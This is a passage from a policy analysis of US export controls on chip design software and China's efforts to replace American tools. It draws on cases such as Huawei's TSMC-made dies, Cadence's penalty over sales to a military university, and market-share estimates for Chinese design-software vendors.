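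They thought intermediaries were the most likely channel. A buyer can set up a shell company in days, while the authorities can take years to shut it down. They cited Huawei's failed attempt to share software licences through a joint project with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics as an example. The attempt shows that Huawei looked for ways around the controls, but it doesn't connect an intermediary to the 2023 chip. The industry officials who spoke to CSIS pointed to piracy instead, and neither account offers direct evidence.

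Stricter checks on customers would hinder intermediaries but would not affect copies already in China. Richardson and Aarne, like Khan, considered moving the software to the cloud, but an industry expert told them that motivated buyers could still gain access through false identities and intermediaries unless vendors also carried out on-site audits.

Richardson and Aarne also questioned the belief that earlier software controls had crippled Huawei. Washington had never restricted design software without also restricting hardware, so analysts may have blamed the software controls for damage caused by the loss of chips and foundries. Huawei's history fits this explanation. Its advanced phone chips disappeared after TSMC stopped making them and returned when SMIC could make them, although Huawei had not regained legal access to the software. One of their supporting examples, that SMIC had stopped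 14-nanometre production within a year of the October 2022 controls, is less certain, because Allen cited a report from June 2023 that SMIC was still delivering such chips.

### The AI chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Allen wrote about Huawei again in March 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which does not discuss design software. He wrote that Huawei's AI chip design "has long been strong" and treated manufacturing as the constraint. SMIC could fit about 80 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processor dies on a wafer, but only about 16 worked fully.

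Huawei had another source. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. That would be enough for a million of the larger Ascend 910C processors, before packaging losses. The foundry mechanism at the centre of Allen's 2022 argument had failed on a large scale, because a foundry can't refuse a forbidden customer it doesn't recognise. It failed even though TSMC had every reason to protect its access to American equipment.

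The episode also weakens the argument that TSMC's checks would expose pirated tools. Someone had to prepare a layout for TSMC's process, using its design kit and compatible software. Either a company in the chain had valid licences or TSMC didn't notice that they were missing, and Allen did not say which.

### Cadence and the military university

In the best-documented leak of design software, Cadence knowingly sold to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put on the Entity List in 2015 for its work on supercomputers. Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to criminal charges over the sales. The bureau's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) lists 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020. Cadence supplied design software, hardware and chip design technology worth $45.3 million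 through an alias, Central South CAD Center. That is more than CSET's estimate of the combined 2019 revenue of all Chinese design software vendors, although the Cadence total covers five years and includes hardware.

Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was, and some concealed it from the company's export compliance staff. But *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes many signs of the customer's identity. Sales staff sent the alias's documents to university email addresses, and technicians installed equipment on a campus that one of them called a military base. Cadence eventually froze the account, then assigned the contracts to Phytium, a chip designer it knew had close links to both the alias and the university. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List in April 2021.

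Cadence did not voluntarily report the conduct. After the two agencies offset their penalties, the criminal and civil total was more than $140 million, about three times the value of the goods. Crowell & Moring adds that Cadence let three other listed organisations, two of them in China, download some of its software.

The case shows that a listed military buyer could obtain American design tools for years. We can't infer from it how often that happens, because nobody knows how many similar sales went undetected. It is probably not typical of them, since investigators could use a US company's emails, sales records and employees. A buyer behind a more careful front leaves fewer traces, and someone using a pirated copy may never deal with the vendor. Known cases therefore set a minimum for evasion and probably over-represent schemes in which the vendor's staff took part. A low number of cases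 wouldn't be reassuring either, because BIS has limited staff to find them. In March 2025 CSIS put its workforce at fewer than 600, for all the goods and countries it covers.

### Tighter checks on foundries

After the TSMC episode, BIS issued its Foundry Rule of January 2025, which requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre processors unless the designer is on an approved list or the foundry can show otherwise. A foundry can therefore no longer accept a shell company's order for such chips just because the company looks harmless. Allen hoped the rule would stop Huawei from getting chips made at TSMC, though he warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order them on Huawei's behalf.

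The rule of November 2026 makes the presumption harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster says the remaining ways to overcome it depend on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid the stricter treatment just by designing through a foreign subsidiary. The change applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

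These checks strengthen the part of Allen's mechanism that failed at TSMC. But they depend on foundries wanting to comply with US law, and SMIC has kept making Huawei's chips despite that law.

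## Market studies of how far Chinese firms can replace American tools

Chinese designers would have less need to pirate or smuggle American tools if they could buy good ones at home. In 2021 Khan and his co-authors judged that they couldn't. In a December 2022 paper, Kleinhans examined how fast that was changing. William Reinsch and Altynay Junusova did the same in an October 2025 paper for CSIS.

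### Kleinhans's forecast

Kleinhans thought the United States and its allies could use design software to hold back Chinese chip design in the medium term. He thought it highly unlikely that a Chinese vendor would offer a complete set of tools for cutting-edge logic chips before 2030, but he expected Chinese alternatives for particular design steps or types of chip much sooner.

Newcomers struggle partly because of cost. The leading vendors spend more than 35 percent of their revenue on research and need many customers to pay for it. Engineers also dislike learning a complicated program from scratch, and fabs may prefer to work with a few large vendors because each vendor needs a fab's help to model a new process.

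But Kleinhans also saw a "virtuous cycle" in China. As Chinese fabs improve, they can give Chinese software vendors better process data. The vendors can then build better tools, and designers become more willing to switch to them. Chinese customers' share of SMIC's revenue had already risen from less than half in the first half of 2016 to nearly 70 percent in the first half of 2022, while the company's wafer output almost tripled.

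The cycle works only if Chinese fabs cooperate with inferior Chinese vendors more readily than foreign fabs do. Kleinhans assumed this and did not try to show it. The growth he described was well under way by 2022, when China had more than 30 design software companies. Many were founded after 2018, and several were founded by former executives of Synopsys or Cadence.

He expected the cycle to stall at about 14 nanometres, because the October 2022 controls were supposed to freeze Chinese fabs there. To go further, Chinese vendors would need process data from TSMC or Samsung, and Washington could easily block that. This part of his forecast now looks wrong, because SMIC mass-produces chips on a process that Epoch AI, an AI research group, places in the 5-to-7-nanometre class. Chinese vendors therefore have a possible domestic partner at nodes where he expected them to have none.

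### The dispute over open-source tools

Kleinhans wanted Washington to restrict commercial tools for advanced chips while funding free, open-source tools for older nodes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such tools, including OpenROAD. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a process design kit for a 130-nanometre process. Foundries normally share these kits only under confidentiality agreements. Kleinhans argued that free tools would let universities, start-ups and makers of military or medical devices design chips that sell in volumes too small to justify the usual cost.

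The objection is that Chinese companies can download the same tools, including companies that American vendors are not allowed to supply. Washington would be paying for software that Chinese designers could use and Chinese vendors could build on. Something similar has happened with RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions. According to Reinsch and Junusova, Huawei's HiSilicon has been using it to replace Arm technology.

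Kleinhans replied that open-source tools were unlikely to match commercial ones this decade, and that foundries were unlikely to publish design kits for their most advanced nodes. Keeping the kits unpublished offers limited protection, because SMIC could privately give its kit to a Chinese company adapting OpenROAD, though that company would still be starting from tools built for much simpler chips. For now, American funding of open-source software probably helps Chinese designers of industrial and car chips far more than it helps designers of AI processors.

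Kleinhans quoted a Cadence blog that called OpenROAD a possible commercial threat to American vendors even if it succeeded only at older nodes, because it could take a lot of revenue from them. That revenue helps pay for the research that keeps them ahead at newer nodes.

### What Chinese vendors can supply

By 2025 Chinese vendors had grown but were still far from replacing the American ones. Reinsch and Junusova cited a 2023 industry report which found that Chinese tools covered about 70 percent of design software categories but did not form a complete chain. China had 82 of the world's 140 design software companies, but only seven of those 82 employed more than 200 people. Chinese companies spent about $270 million a year on research, compared with $4.6 billion for the industry worldwide.

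The change since CSET's study is clearest in the workforce. CSET counted about 1,500 engineers in China, while Reinsch and Junusova put the number of design software professionals there at 4,500, out of 43,000 worldwide. The definitions may differ, but probably not enough to explain a threefold increase.

Empyrean remains the largest Chinese vendor. According to Kleinhans, its only complete design flow in 2022 was for analogue chips, and it hoped to offer one for cutting-edge logic chips by 2030. By 2025 it claimed to support designs down to 7 nanometres. Such claims can mislead, because a vendor can "support" a node with a single simulator. Randall wrote in TechNode (2025) that Empyrean and its rival Primarius covered only part of the flow at 7 and 5 nanometres. The Chinese tools that had passed customers' trials were mainly for analogue chips or older nodes.

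Reinsch and Junusova put Empyrean's share of the Chinese market at 6 percent in 2024. Kleinhans estimated that the market was worth between $1.37 billion and $1.89 billion in 2021, when Empyrean's revenue was $84 million. Even if all its sales were in China, its share that year was between 4 and 6 percent, so Empyrean may have grown only a little faster than the market. In December 2024 BIS added the company to the Entity List, which restricted its access to American technology, and the state-owned China Electronics Corporation took control of it.

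American tools are also harder to displace at some steps than their overall share suggests. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong's *EDA Market Primer* (2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that one Synopsys program has about 85 percent of the market for synthesis, another has more than 90 percent for final timing checks, and Siemens's Calibre has at least 85 percent for checks against the fab's rules. Foundries require designers to use specific programs for the final checks. At the leading nodes, remaking a chip because of a design mistake costs $50 million to $100 million and takes six to twelve months, so few designers will risk using a new tool that may still have bugs.

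Reinsch and Junusova began by calling the replacement of American technology a significant threat to US leadership, but concluded that shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement of export controls were more prevalent threats in chip design. They cited an industry forecast that the United States would lack 67,000 chip engineers, computer scientists and technicians by 2030. As evidence of weak enforcement, they cited the trade through shell companies and resellers.

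The ranking is plausible for the next few years, given how much Chinese vendors still lack. But the paper does not measure the three threats on a common scale, and it reports a shortage of 200,000 workers in China's chip industry. The Electronic System Design Alliance, the trade body for design software companies, helped fund the paper, as did the equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation. American vendors benefit from the argument that controls backfire, which is a reason to treat the paper's opening claim with some care. The alliance's interests are mixed, though, since its members in 2022 included Empyrean and four other Chinese companies.

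### Reading the market shares

Estimates of the three largest vendors' share of the world market range from about 70 percent to more than 85 percent. TechNode gave about 70 percent in 2025, and Reinsch and Junusova gave figures between 70 and 78 percent. Kundojjala and colleagues put the share above 85 percent in May 2026, or around $16 billion of an $18 billion market.

Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. The $16 billion includes core IP, simulation software and emulators, which are large machines that imitate a chip before it is made. It also includes Ansys, a simulation software maker that Synopsys bought in July 2025. Reinsch and Junusova had listed Ansys among the smaller competitors. In a market of this size, an acquisition that moves $1 billion of sales to the big three raises their share by more than five percentage points, even if no customer changes tools.

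The $18 billion total also seems to omit Arm, the largest seller of core IP, because it leaves only about $2 billion for the other vendors, and Arm alone probably earns more than that. The 85 percent figure reasonably measures the three companies' dominance of their own product lines, but it doesn't show that Chinese designers became more dependent on them after 2019.

TechNode reported that the big three's share of the Chinese market fell from over 90 percent in 2019 to around 80 percent in 2025. Reinsch and Junusova took their figures for 2021 and 2023 from ICwise, a Shanghai consultancy, and also tracked the share of Chinese vendors.

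| Year | Big three's share of sales in China | Chinese vendors' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 6.2% |
| 2019 | over 90% | – |
| 2020 | – | 11.5% |
| 2021 | 90% | – |
| 2022 | – | 12.5% |
| 2023 | about 80% | – |
| 2025 | about 80% | – |

These numbers can't all come from the same count. If the big three had 90 percent in 2021, Chinese vendors had at most 10 percent that year, yet the table puts their share above that both before and after. Reinsch and Junusova also wrote elsewhere in the paper that the big three held nearly 70 percent of the Chinese market. The safest reading is that the American vendors lost roughly ten points in six years and still make about four fifths of the sales.

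Whether export controls caused the fall depends partly on when it happened. ICwise's figures show it happening between 2021 and 2023, when Washington was extending its controls. The Chinese vendors' figures show most of their gains coming between 2018 and 2020, before any broad restriction on design software, although Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in 2019 may have alarmed other buyers. Beijing wanted Chinese vendors to have 22 percent of the market by 2025, but one forecast put their share at 14 percent.

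Smaller vendors in Europe, Japan and India also sell in China, so Chinese companies do not win every sale the Americans lose. Chinese companies have also tried to buy foreign vendors. Kleinhans recounts that in August 2022 the British government blocked the Chinese start-up UniVista from acquiring Pulsic, a British design software company.

### What the 2025 cutoff revealed

During the six weeks of broad restrictions in 2025, analysts could see what happened when all of China, not just Huawei, lost normal access to the big three's tools.

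The vendors had substantial revenue at risk. Synopsys got 16 percent of its revenue, roughly $1 billion, from China in its 2024 fiscal year. Six weeks of those sales would be a little over $100 million, and Synopsys could still complete some of the delayed sales afterwards. Its revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 percent over the 2025 fiscal year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Management said customers it could no longer supply were turning to alternatives, typically from local companies.

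Cadence, by contrast, was subject to the same cutoff, but its Chinese revenue grew by more than it had forecast that year. If Chinese designers had abandoned American tools in large numbers, both companies should have suffered. Synopsys also had trouble with its core IP business that year, and it may have lost some Chinese orders to Cadence.

The cutoff was only partial in those weeks, because Chinese designers' installed tools kept working. According to TechNode, designers had limited access to support portals, and companies whose contracts were about to expire could face delays.

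Empyrean gained an opening, and one of its marketing directors told a conference in Nanjing that the company aimed to join the top tier of vendors while its American competitors struggled to sell in China. TechNode argued that a lasting ban could help Chinese vendors because it would force designers to use their tools, and software improves when customers run into its bugs. But TechNode gave no figures for new orders, and six weeks is hardly long enough for a designer to test a new tool, let alone finish a chip with it.

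The episode is weak evidence about long-run delay for the same reason. An advanced chip takes one to two years to design, so missing one or two updates to a design kit matters far less than missing two years of them. Companies may also have postponed decisions because they expected Washington and Beijing to reach a deal.

The threat of restrictions may have outlasted the restrictions themselves. Reinsch and Junusova expected Washington's use of the controls as leverage in negotiations to speed up China's effort to stop relying on American suppliers, and they reported that Beijing was directing state funds to Empyrean. Chinese chip designers now have reason to keep a second set of tools ready even if they prefer Synopsys. Doing so would strengthen Chinese vendors without slowing Chinese chip development.

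### Lost sales and the American lead

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (CSIS, 2026), Charles Wessner argued that chip controls in general can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. He said Washington should combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home. *Balancing the Ledger*, an earlier CSIS assessment, explains that one risk of controls is that American companies lose sales in China and then have less money for the next generation of technology.

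Synopsys spends 34 percent of its revenue on research. At that rate, its Chinese sales of about $1 billion would fund about $340 million of research, more than all Chinese design software vendors together were spending.

However, the industry has been growing by 13 percent a year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, largely because companies such as Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips. At that rate, the vendors could replace their Chinese revenue in little more than a year, though Synopsys grew by only about 3 percent in fiscal 2025, excluding Ansys. Losing the Chinese market entirely would hurt the American vendors but probably wouldn't end their technical lead by itself. They would lose more if Chinese vendors used a protected home market to become competitive abroad. One Chinese vendor, Primarius, already made about half of its sales outside China in 2021.

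### Whether design or manufacturing holds back Chinese AI chips

A ban on design software can reduce China's supply of AI chips only if design is, or becomes, what limits that supply. China's overall shortage of AI chips is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

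The estimate doesn't separate the effects of weak designs from those of weak manufacturing. Most of the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs, many of which reportedly contain processor dies made by TSMC, so the site isn't a test of Chinese manufacturing alone.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese-made HBM alone. That total comes from multiplying Nvidia's lead in usable HBM, about 73 times as much, by its lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM, 2.7 times as much.

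Better design tools would mainly affect the 2.7-fold difference. Even if perfect software eliminated it, Huawei would still be 73 times behind. Imported memory and chips that don't use HBM reduce the real gap to about 25 times, but they do so by easing the manufacturing limit.

Huawei's newest designs also look like responses to manufacturing problems. The Ascend 950, which went into mass production in early 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because SMIC's process leaves too many defects on large ones. One version of the chip apparently uses slower memory because HBM is scarce.

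Huawei lost American software updates in 2020 but still designed the 950 for a newer SMIC process, so somebody made its design tools work with that process. Reinsch and Junusova reported that Huawei had bought ten-year licences for tools that work down to 7 nanometres, which might be part of the explanation. Chinese tools are less likely to explain the whole design, since TechNode wrote in 2025 that the Ascend chips still relied on imported ones. It is unknown how much time or performance Huawei lost. Epoch AI's model would not separate the effect of inferior tools from that of SMIC's process, since both would appear only as a weaker chip.

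Design could account for more of Nvidia's total advantage than it does today if Chinese manufacturing improves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times by 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Much of the gap in computing power per gigabyte will still come from manufacturing, because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

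If Chinese fabs improve, design software might become a tighter limit than manufacturing. If SMIC learned to make gate-all-around transistors, Chinese designers would need tools that US rules have kept from them since 2022, because old copies of FinFET tools wouldn't work for those designs. Kleinhans thought the control on gate-all-around tools would probably be enough on its own if Washington only wanted to curb Chinese chip design. This won't be tested for some years, since Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade.

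Packaging could make the problem arise sooner. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, although SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The December 2024 controls cover some of the software for designing multi-die packages.

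Kleinhans's virtuous cycle suggests that a software limit might not last, since SMIC could bring in Chinese vendors about two years before production begins, as early as TSMC brings in American ones. The length of any delay would then depend on how far Chinese tools trailed Chinese fabs. Controls on equipment affect both the fabs and the tools, because they leave Chinese software vendors without an advanced fab to learn from.
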